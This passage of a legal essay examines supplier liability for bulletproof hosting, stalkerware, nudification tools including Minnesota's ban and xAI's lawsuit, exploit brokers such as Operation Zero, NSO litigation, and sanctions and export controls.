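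Both men received far shorter sentences than Maksim Silnikau, who got 16 years for running a ransomware service. Because they pleaded guilty, neither case produced a ruling on how much a host must know about its customers' crimes. Governments have since sanctioned other hosts, including ZServers, Aeza and Media Land.

### The protection that bulletproof hosts give up

A host liable for everything on its servers would have to inspect all of it or turn away any customer who looked risky. European and American legislators have therefore protected hosts that act on what they learn. Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that a customer stores if it has no actual knowledge of it, or if it removes the material promptly once it knows. To avoid liability for damages, a host relying on its lack of knowledge must also have been unaware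 of facts that made the illegality apparent. The act requires hosts to provide a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise and well-founded report counts as giving the host knowledge.

The Trier judges thought an earlier version of this rule protected CyberBunker's operators from the aiding charges. The BGH disagreed, although it accepted that the rule applies in criminal cases and covers a host's individual employees. In its view, the rule protects neutral, largely automatic storage. CyberBunker sold storage together with concealment from the police, and the court thought letting it invoke the rule would be an abuse of EU law. The protection would also have ended when the operators learned of a specific crime and carried on hosting. The first reason matters more for bulletproof hosts because it applies even to a host that has never read a complaint. The preamble to the Digital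 Services Act likewise excludes from protection providers that deliberately collaborate with customers in illegal activities, such as a service whose main purpose is to facilitate them.

The American copyright safe harbour, in section 512 of the Copyright Act, protects a host from damages over infringing files that its customers store. To qualify, the host must have the policy on repeat infringers that came up in *Cox* and must remove the files promptly after a proper notice. MaxiDed rejected these conditions in advance by advertising servers on which it would ignore copyright notices. The safe harbour is no defence to a charge of fraud or hacking.

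Even when a host gives up the safe harbour, the copyright owner still has to prove its case, which since *Cox* means proving that the host intended the infringement. Ignoring notices is not enough, but advertising that you will ignore them looks much more like the active encouragement in *Grokster*. In 2016 a customer of the Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied said he planned to stream live sport and asked whether the DMCA would be a problem. The company answered, "DMCA is USA law. We are not in the USA." However, European law applied in the Netherlands, and it already protected a host only if it removed illegal material that it knew about.

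## Stalkerware and other products banned for their design

In most of the cases so far, prosecutors had to connect the supplier to somebody else's crime, which they failed to do on the aiding charges against CyberBunker's operators. A legislature can remove that requirement by banning a product because of its design. Making or selling the product is then an offence even if no customer ever uses it, so prosecutors need neither a victim nor a guilty buyer. They still have to show that the product falls within the ban, which is difficult when lawful products can do much the same things.

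### Devices for secret eavesdropping

Congress took this approach to bugging equipment in 1968. Section 2512 of the federal criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) makes it a crime to manufacture, possess or sell a device whose design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the government can confiscate the devices.

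The defendant must act intentionally, and must know or have "reason to know" that the design has this character. Reason to know is easier to prove than the intent that aiding and abetting requires. A shopkeeper who sells hidden microphones without thinking about what they are for may still have reason to know, so something close to negligence is enough to meet the knowledge requirement. Prosecutors must also show a link to the mail or to interstate or foreign trade, which almost anything sold online has.

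The 1968 law bans devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting conversations. The Senate committee behind the law gave examples that included a transmitter disguised as a martini olive and microphones hidden in cuff links and fountain pens. A tape recorder can also capture a private conversation, but most people want one for dictation, lectures or music. Because the test concerns the design, a particular tape recorder would still be lawful to make even if half its buyers hid it under a spouse's bed. The olive transmitter would still be banned even if a buyer wanted it only for a collection.

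Section 2512 applies only to the interception of communications. Federal law does not count signals from a tracking device as electronic communications, so an app that only showed a jealous man where his girlfriend's phone was would probably fall outside the section.

Advertising is a separate offence, which covers both banned devices and ordinary devices promoted for secret interception. A shop may sell a tape recorder but may not advertise it for hiding under a bed to record people secretly.

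Section 2512 allows telephone companies, government agencies and their contractors to make and buy these devices in the normal course of their work, but it has no general exemption for a researcher who builds a bug to learn how to detect one.

### Hacking tools in Europe

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that the United States and most European countries have joined, extends this approach to hacking tools. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a program met this test. They also rejected a ban on everything that criminals might misuse, and chose "primarily" as a compromise.

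Article 6 does not apply when the purpose is lawful, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and the testers use many of the same programs as thieves.

The United States joined with a reservation that lets it exempt programs designed primarily to damage data or disrupt systems. A programmer who sells a ransomware kit for a flat fee therefore commits no American design offence, but he would commit one with his first sale of an eavesdropping app.

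Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, liability depends on intent or belief, not on a program's design. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending someone to use it for computer intrusion or damage, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. A firm may therefore sell a password-cracking program to professional testers, but someone who sells the same program to a teenager who boasts about hacking his school is probably guilty.

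This spares courts from classifying programs, but it worries security researchers because anyone who publishes a testing tool knows that some criminals will download it, and section 3A has no express exception for testing. The guidance for English prosecutors partly fills this gap by telling them to consider whether the tool was developed solely for crime and whether it is widely sold and used for legitimate purposes. Design therefore still matters, but only when prosecutors assess how likely misuse is.

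### pcTattletale and StealthGenie

Bryan Fleming, who ran his business from Michigan, began selling an app called pcTattletale in 2017 or earlier. After a buyer installed it on someone's phone or computer, it secretly recorded video of everything that person did on the device, and the buyer could watch the video from a remote dashboard, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*.

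In June 2021 Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) began investigating pcTattletale and more than 100 other websites that sold stalkerware, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*. That November an HSI agent, Nick Jones, posed as a marketer who would promote the app for a commission and wrote to Fleming. Fleming sent him four banners, one of which called the app the "#1 catch a cheater spy app." He remarked that more women wanted to catch their men than the reverse. Days later Jones posed as a woman who wanted to put the app on her boyfriend's phone, and Fleming offered to help. Jones paid $99.99 for a subscription covering three devices. In January 2022 he installed the app on an agency phone and used it to monitor messages, browsing and location.

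Jones's test showed what the app could do, so prosecutors did not have to find a spied-on partner willing to testify. They still had to show that secret interception was its main use. Fleming's marketing made it hard to believe that the app was mainly for innocent uses, such as an employer recording the screens of staff who have agreed to it or a parent monitoring a young child's tablet. In a YouTube video he recommended the app for checking on a dishonest spouse and said that the phone's owner "won't be able to see it." His website carried a warning not to break the law, but also a claim to have helped "thousands of spouses." In 2019 a customer worried that the purchase would appear on a boyfriend's credit card receipt, and Fleming replied that it could appear as a "generic computer scan."

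The test in Section 2512 is based on a product's design, but the same code can be used to secretly monitor a six-year-old or a wife. For software that parents might also buy, the seller's advertisements and emails may be the best evidence of what the design is mainly for.

Fleming pleaded guilty to one count in January 2026. In April a federal judge in San Diego fined him $5,000 and sentenced him to the one day he had already served, plus supervised release, according to Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. The fine equals the cost of fifty subscriptions at the price Jones paid. Fleming's business had already closed in 2024, after a data breach exposed more than 138,000 customers.

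The previous conviction, in 2014, was of Hammad Akbar, a Pakistani man whose company sold StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on mobile phones. He also pleaded guilty and avoided prison, but his fine was $500,000, a hundred times Fleming's. Because both men pleaded guilty, neither court ruled on when a phone app is "primarily useful" for secret interception, or on how well the word "device," written for hidden microphones, fits software.

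### Why so few cases followed

HSI learned of more than 100 websites, but Fleming's is the only conviction known to have come from the investigation. *18 USC Sec. 2512*, a page by TRAC, a Syracuse University research centre that compiles federal court records, lists two prosecutions under the section in fiscal year 2026. Such prosecutions need not involve phone apps.

Many operators are abroad, beyond the reach of American police, according to Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Others hide behind foreign shell companies or market their apps for monitoring children and employees, the security company Malwarebytes explained in *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026). Fleming did business from Michigan under his own name and advertised to suspicious spouses. A more careful seller could greatly weaken a case against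 himself by rewriting his website, without changing the app.

Light sentences may discourage prosecutors too. Fleming's case took four and a half years from the start of the investigation to the plea and ended in a $5,000 fine, whereas ransomware developers have gone to prison for more than a decade. Galperin thinks stalkerware companies operate openly because the authorities have let them. Even so, a study she worked on found 17 products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021, so the trade may be shrinking slowly.

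### Regulators' orders and victims' lawsuits

Regulators have an easier task because they usually don't need to prove a guilty state of mind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it accused Support King, the company behind an app called SpyFone, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, of selling secret access to people's movements and phone activity and of failing to protect the data. They settled, and the FTC's order banned both from the surveillance business, the first ban of its kind. It also required them to delete the data and warn the owners of monitored phones. The order covers monitoring apps in general, so Zuckerman could not avoid it by calling a new app a parental control. In December 2025 the FTC refused his request to lift the order.

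New York's attorney general reached a settlement in 2023 with Patrick Hinchy, whose 16 companies sold apps including Auto Forward and Highster Mobile. He agreed to pay $410,000, 82 times Fleming's fine, and to make the apps alert the owner of a monitored phone. The alert removes the secrecy that section 2512 targets, but honest parents and employers can still use the apps.

People whose messages an app has copied can also sue, sometimes even if they never owned the device. Javier Luis became friends online with a married woman. Her husband was suspicious and installed WebWatcher, Awareness Technologies' monitoring program, on a computer she used. It captured her messages to Luis, who sued the company. A trial judge dismissed the claim, but the federal appeals court in Cincinnati revived it in *Luis v. Zang* (2016).

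Luis alleged that WebWatcher sent the messages to Awareness's own servers almost as soon as someone typed them, and that the husband read them from there. The appeals court held that, if this was true, Awareness itself had intercepted the messages, which would make it the principal offender rather than a helper. The court also let Luis sue over the alleged breach of section 2512, reasoning that a company that makes, markets and operates such a program plays an active part in the interception, unlike someone who merely possesses one. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to assume that Luis's allegations were true.

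A company whose program saved everything on the husband's own computer would have had a better defence to the first claim. AI models differ in the same way. A hosted model generates every image on its provider's servers, but an open-weight model runs on the user's machine, possibly without its developer ever knowing.

### Minnesota's ban and xAI's challenge

Nudification tools, or "nudify" apps, turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. At first, legislators mostly punished the people who made or shared the pictures. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that in May 2026 Minnesota became the first American state to ban the tools outright, though Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at their operators. Three women had told Minnesota legislators that a man they had trusted had made such images of them and dozens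 of others. Only one legislator voted against the bill.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls" a website, program or other service from letting users nudify images with it. An image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original did not and is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person depicted. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their losses. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so one customer who made ten pictures could cost a company $5 million.

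Unlike section 2512, the law does not require that a service be primarily useful for nudification, so it covers a general image editor that only very rarely undresses someone in a photograph. Nor does it require that the company know, or have reason to know, that its service can do this. The main exemption is for tools that require the user's "technical skill," meaning substantial skill and judgment in shaping the picture, which protects traditional photo-editing software.

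Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on 27 July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. Victims had already sued for damages over its image tool, Grok Imagine. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

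The company argues that the law restricts free speech, covers images that the person depicted agreed to, and punishes companies that ban nudification and enforce the ban. Some of Musk's critics agree. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law could apply to someone editing a photograph of himself in a way he likes. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposes the final one.

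The state replies that it is regulating what a tool does, so the First Amendment protects Grok's nudification feature no more than it protects a burglar's lock picks. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also says that obvious parody is exempt because nobody would believe it, and that consenting adults can take a nude photograph instead. The state accepts that the law is broader than its name suggests, and that a realistic image putting a fully clothed person into a Speedo would be illegal.

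The office also argues that nudification technology has hardly any legitimate uses. That is plausible for an app that does nothing else, but people also use Grok Imagine to make colouring pages and restore family photographs, so the argument works only if judges treat nudification as a separate feature. xAI helped the state's argument by saying that it could disable the feature selectively. However, filters are imperfect, and xAI has begun suing users who it says got around its filters.

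The state is less convincing about the missing mental element. It says xAI obviously knows about the abuse, because the company reported suspending 50,000 accounts and sending more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children in 2026 alone. But a company with no such history would be just as liable, because the statute does not require knowledge. The office also quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Grokster* that suing the distributor may be the only practical remedy when a product has too many unlawful users to pursue. The companies in that case had promoted piracy, however, while Minnesota's law also applies to companies that never promoted nudification.

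Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI appeals, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is little guide to who will win. xAI had originally asked for protection only for itself, and other companies may not be able to rely on the order.

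### Whether a ban reaches the general model

Suppose a small company builds an undressing app on a general image model that someone else developed. Any of these laws on nudification tools would probably cover the app. Whether a law also covers the model's developer depends on how the legislature defined the product.

A test like "primarily useful" would usually spare the developer, because a general model has many other uses. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 uses a similarly narrow definition for child abuse images, making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating them. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on abuse images has adapted it, and so is guilty even without generating an image. The company that released the original model did not make it for that purpose. The Act also outlaws nudification tools.

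A developer may want to check whether its model can produce child abuse images, but generating one as a test could be a crime. The British government responded by letting ministers authorise AI companies and child protection organisations to run these tests. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention similarly protects authorised testing of computer systems.

Minnesota's definition could reach the model's developer as well as the app's maker. A company that hosts a model controls a "service," and the app's customers use it indirectly, though the company could argue that its only user is the app's maker. Releasing the model with open weights might not help, because the developer still owns the software and the law also covers downloads. The exemption for technical skill doesn't clearly apply either. Installing a model takes some skill, but a user needs little skill to shape the picture by typing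 a sentence.

The European Union's approach falls between the British and Minnesotan ones. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. It covers AI systems made to produce child abuse images or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems sold without reasonable safeguards against producing such images. The ban therefore applies to general image tools, but their providers can comply by adding reasonable safeguards. Minnesota's law doesn't allow this, however good a company's filters are. The AI Act treats finished systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them, and this ban applies to systems. A developer that supplies only the model could therefore argue that the app maker is responsible for the safeguards.

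xAI's lawsuit is unlikely to show how American courts would divide that responsibility, because xAI both develops the model and runs the app.

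## Exploit brokers, sanctions and export controls

When Congress banned devices for secret eavesdropping, it let government agencies and their contractors keep buying them. Such buyers also make up most of the lawful market for exploits. Code that unlocks a suspect's iPhone for a detective with a warrant would also unlock it for a thief, and no American statute makes simply selling that code a crime. Whether a sale is lawful therefore depends mainly on who is buying.

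### A trade that governments rely on

A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone's software can report it to the phone's maker, which may pay a reward and will try to fix the flaw. A broker or government contractor may pay much more, because it wants the flaw to stay open. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a set of exploits that could take over an iPhone or Android phone, and said its customers were outside NATO. An update from Apple or Google can make an exploit worthless, so buyers often pay in installments while it keeps working.

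Uren (2025) argues in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that governments cannot do without private exploit developers. The National Security Agency saves its exploits for targets it expects to watch for years, and does not want another agency to use them up on short operations. The FBI's cases are shorter, and it may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies could not build exploits themselves. This is a good argument for contractors that sell to a few known agencies, but not for brokers who will sell to almost anyone.

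### Export licences

Forty-two countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use exports through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States, most of Europe and Russia belong to it, but China and Israel do not. The Arrangement's control lists have no legal force until a member writes them into its own regulations, and each government makes its own decisions on licence applications.

In December 2013 the members added rules on intrusion software, defined roughly as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's defences, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program follow an outsider's instructions. The controls apply to systems and programs designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. They do not apply to the intrusion software itself, because a traveller might then need a licence to take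 an infected laptop across a border. The controls clearly cover a spyware company's control system, but it is less clear whether they cover an exploit sold on its own.

The US Commerce Department proposed in 2015 to require a licence for such exports to every country except Canada. Security companies protested that an American who found a flaw might need a licence before explaining it to a colleague in Germany. The department dropped that version, and in 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted people who share technical details to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.

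The American rules took effect in March 2022. A broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets sellers supply most customers without a licence. It does not cover government customers, or most private ones, in countries that Washington regards as security risks, such as Russia and China. A seller also loses the exception if he knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without its owner's permission. A testing company in Paris can buy without a licence, but a Russian ministry would need one, which the Commerce Department would almost certainly refuse.

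A case under the separate arms export rules shows how much a licence matters. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had worked in American intelligence or the armed forces, worked for an American company licensed to help the United Arab Emirates with surveillance. They then moved to an Emirati company and did similar work without a licence, including building exploits that needed no click from the victim. In 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million, and prosecutors deferred charges of breaking the export rules and conspiring to hack.

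U.S. export licensing also does not cover a Russian broker's purchase of an exploit from a Russian researcher, and Israel's own government decides where Israeli spyware may be exported.

### Peter Williams and the eight exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. He later ran Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the American government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploits or parts of exploits from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero.

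Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reports that Williams did business as "John Taylor". His first contract was worth about $240,000, and under a later one he was to receive $2 million for a single tool. Operation Zero made the first payment after checking that the code worked, and further payments depended on it continuing to work. Like the developers of ransomware services, Williams kept helping after the sale, and in one contract he promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

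Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its products, and had Williams supervise the person running the internal inquiry. He kept selling, and in June 2025 he agreed to a $500,000 sale and sent the code. A few days later he met FBI agents to discuss the theft.

In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. His contracts had promised more than $4 million, and he forfeited $1.3 million, a house and his watches and jewellery. He admitted causing his employer a loss of $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That figure seems to have come from his own estimate of the value of two of the tools. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but the judge later ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, Zero Day reported.

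Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, which means taking an owner's valuable secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had used the exploits, or that Williams cared what the buyer did with them. His lawyer sought a shorter sentence, arguing that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that nothing showed Williams knew the broker would pass them to the Russian government, but neither point was a defence to the charge.

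If Williams had written the same exploits at home and sold them to the same broker, he would not have stolen anything. Prosecutors would have had to rely on export or sanctions law, or prove that he meant to help with a break-in.

Sellers also lose control of where an exploit goes next. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, and he sold the Russians at least one more tool anyway. Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, spread further. Google's researchers first saw a surveillance company's customer using it in February 2025, and by July they suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Criminals in China later had it too. Google did not know how the kit had spread but suspected a market in "second hand" exploits, according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence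 Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026).

Two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Nobody has established that Williams sold it. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls the secrecy of brokers and resellers a gap in current policy. An export licence names the first buyer, so it does little to prevent resale to later ones.

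### WhatsApp against NSO

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, a finished product that combines exploits with software that takes over a phone. In 2019, attacks that delivered Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp users. WhatsApp sued NSO for damages. NSO argued that it acted for foreign governments and shared their immunity, but a US appeals court rejected that argument in 2021.

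WhatsApp accused NSO itself of misusing WhatsApp's servers, so it did not have to show that NSO had assisted a customer's crime. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and for breaching its contract with WhatsApp. She also penalised the company for withholding evidence, according to EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers*.

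A jury then awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages, some 376 times as much. In October 2025, Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive and reduced it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The final judgment was for $4,447,190 in total.

Hamilton also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. In December, she refused to suspend the order while NSO appealed. The appeal covers liability, damages and the order, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

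The order has proved difficult to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing a Meta engineer's statement that he had found 23 new accounts resembling earlier NSO test accounts. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had recognised them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to hide better. In October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing and said WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk", according to Smalley's (2026) *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*.

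People targeted with Pegasus have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Journalists and other staff at El Faro, a news outlet in El Salvador, sued NSO in California after the spyware was used against them at least 226 times. A judge dismissed their claim in September 2026 because they had not shown that it belonged in California, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026).

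### The two powers used against Operation Zero

American courts could imprison Williams, but Sergey Zelenyuk, who owns Operation Zero, was in Russia. On 24 February 2026, the day Williams was sentenced, the Treasury and the State Department sanctioned Zelenyuk and his company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains the two different powers they used.

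The Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and five associated people and companies under Executive Order 13694. President Obama signed the order in 2015 to address serious cyberattacks, and later presidents have amended it.

The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that no administration had applied before. It covers foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy, and those who give such a theft significant support. For each company the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. The State Department chose an asset freeze, a ban on American investment, and bars on large loans, foreign exchange and banking transactions.

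Unlike the executive order, the act requires knowledge. A Treasury listing already has most of the act's effects, so the act probably made little practical difference to Operation Zero. It may matter more to other brokers, because it lets the government treat a dealer in stolen exploits much like the thief.

### How designation works

Executive Order 13694 covers people who carry out or are complicit in certain harmful cyber activities, and anyone who gives material support, including to a person already on the sanctions list. The Treasury used this ground against Azizjon Mamashoyev, who runs another exploit brokerage, and Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of a ransomware gang. It could list them for helping Zelenyuk, whether or not they had hacked anyone. Anyone who now gives Mamashoyev material support can be listed too.

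In June 2025 President Trump limited the order to foreign targets, so the Treasury can no longer use it to list an American company. It can still fine an American company for dealing with people on the list.

No judge approves a listing in advance. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs sanctions, collects evidence and decides whether it has reason to believe that the person meets one of the grounds for listing. That evidence may include hearsay, press reports and classified material. Targets normally find out from the announcement, because a warning would give them time to move their money.

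A person sanctioned by OFAC can sue afterwards, but the court will not decide the case from scratch. It reviews only whether OFAC followed the law and acted rationally on substantial evidence, which can be less than the evidence needed to win a civil case. A host that would be acquitted of aiding a crime could easily lose such a lawsuit.

A designation freezes everything the person owns that is in the United States or held by an American anywhere. The person still owns the property but cannot use or sell it without a licence, and whoever holds it must report it. The freeze also covers any company in which listed people together own at least 50 per cent, even if the company itself is not listed.

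The usual way off the list is to petition OFAC, arguing that it was wrong or that circumstances have changed. Since June 2026 petitioners have been able to file online and ask for some of the unclassified information behind the decision, according to OFAC (2026). In July OFAC removed 84 names, but many belonged to people who had died, companies that had closed, or people listed more than twenty years earlier with too few details to identify them, according to Willkie (2026). The removals are therefore weak evidence of a living person's chances of getting off the list.

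### Intellexa and the removals

Whether a spyware maker stays under sanctions depends on the government that keeps the list. In 2024 the Biden administration sanctioned seven people and six companies connected with Intellexa, the group that sold Predator, a rival to Pegasus. They included Sara Hamou, who had provided management services, Andrea Gambazzi, who owned a company that processed payments, and Merom Harpaz, a senior executive. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury took all three off the list, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*.

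The announcement gave no reason. The Treasury later told Reuters that it had followed its normal process for petitions, and that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, replied that the public deserved to see the evidence.

Less than two months later, an Athens court convicted Hamou, Intellexa's founder Tal Dilian and two others over the use of Predator in Greece. The court sentenced each of them to eight years, suspended while they appeal, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. The offences included illegal access to information systems, which many people would call hacking. The verdict makes the Treasury's unexplained removal look bad, but it does not show that the Treasury was wrong, because someone can be guilty of past crimes and still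 have left the business.

The sanctions did not put Intellexa out of business. After the first round, researchers found signs of new customers in countries including Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Use of Predator appeared to slow in 2025, but customers were still deploying it.

The Trump administration temporarily revived an immigration agency's contract with Paragon, another spyware company, after the Biden administration had paused it, according to Michigan Public (2026). NSO has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2021, which means exports to it require licences but its assets are not frozen. An American firm has since bought NSO, and in May 2026 a Democratic member of Congress demanded to know how close the company was to the administration, according to the Office of Rep. Summer Lee's *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (2026). A criminal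 conviction would be much harder for a new administration to undo than measures like these.

### ZServers, Aeza and Media Land

Sanctions suit bulletproof hosts because the Treasury can list a company for material support, which covers renting a server to a ransomware gang. German judges acquitted CyberBunker's operators of aiding their customers' crimes because there was no proof that the operators had known about particular crimes. The Treasury did not need such proof when it listed three Russian hosts in 2025: ZServers in February, Aeza in July and Media Land in November.

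Dutch police took 127 of ZServers' machines in Amsterdam offline at about the time the company was sanctioned, so it lost equipment as well as business partners.

Aeza rented servers to the operators of Lumma and Meduza, two programs that steal passwords, and to the BianLian ransomware group, according to the Treasury. It also hosted Blacksprut, a Russian drug market. On 1 July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned the company, its leaders and its affiliates, including one in Britain.

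Aeza responded by changing the name on its internet addresses. From about 20 July the security company Silent Push saw blocks of these addresses move to a network belonging to Hypercore, a British-registered company with no public history as a bulletproof host. According to the Treasury, Aeza's managers were trying to remove every visible link between the company and its infrastructure. Aeza's new director and another associate helped, as did companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The Treasury sanctioned Hypercore and these people and companies on 19 November, the same day as Media Land.

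Aeza therefore stayed in business under another name for about four months. To do this, it had to set up companies and new ways to take payment, and anyone who had been watching its addresses could see where they went. But registering a company in Britain takes a day or so, while an investigation takes months. The Treasury has not said how many of Aeza's criminal customers left, so nobody can tell whether there were fewer attacks as a result.

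The sanctions probably affected Aeza's owners much less than the companies outside Russia that sold it connections or equipment, since those companies now had a legal reason to stop. Russian police had arrested two of Aeza's leaders over the drug market in April 2025, before the listing. The listing of Media Land did not bring its owner within reach of American courts either.

### Code that nobody owns

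Some things cannot be put on a sanctions list. In August 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. Tornado Cash is the cryptocurrency mixer whose developer, Roman Storm, later stood trial. The listing included the addresses of its smart contracts, which made it illegal for Americans to use them, and six users sued.

The cyber sanctions order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the smart contracts Tornado Cash's developers could no longer change were not property. It reasoned that nobody could own them because nobody could alter or withdraw them or stop anyone from using them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that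 they were contracts or services, because a contract needs at least two parties and the software was a tool rather than a service. It left any updating of the law to Congress.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025 but kept the separate listing of Roman Semenov, another of the founders. The decision protects software that no one can control, but not the people who wrote it or make money from it. A company that operates a service will hardly ever be able to rely on the decision.

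The developer of an open-weight AI model cannot recall files that others have downloaded, which resembles the situation in the Tornado Cash case. But it usually keeps the copyright and sets the licence terms, so it still owns something that a government could freeze.

### What lawful suppliers have to check

A lawful supplier is unlikely to be put on a sanctions list, but it can violate sanctions by serving a customer who is on one. Even a free account can count as a service to a listed person. The Treasury's civil penalties are strict liability, so not knowing who the customer was is no defence. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for each violation was the larger of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. A deliberate violation is a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

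Microsoft's 2023 settlement with OFAC shows how an ordinary software company can break these rules. In 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft and its subsidiaries provided software and services to companies on sanctions lists or to people in sanctioned places, mostly in Russia and Crimea. Much of the problem was that Microsoft sold licences through resellers and did not always find out who the final customers were. Its screening also missed some names in Cyrillic and some subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. Microsoft reported the apparent violations itself and paid OFAC about $3 million, when the maximum penalty was more than $400 million.

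A model provider that sells through resellers could make the same mistakes. Under *Cox*, even many notices of infringement do not make a provider liable for its customers' piracy, but under sanctions law a provider can be liable for selling to a single sanctioned customer, even without any notice. American companies are not generally required to screen every customer, but a provider that does not check its customers against the sanctions list risks selling to someone on it.

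Checking names against the sanctions list is not enough either. A provider that accepted Hypercore as a customer in August 2025 would not have found it on the list. The provider could still have broken the law if listed people owned at least half of Hypercore, or if the service was really for Aeza. To detect this, it would have had to check who owned Hypercore, and perhaps whether Hypercore's addresses had recently belonged to Aeza.

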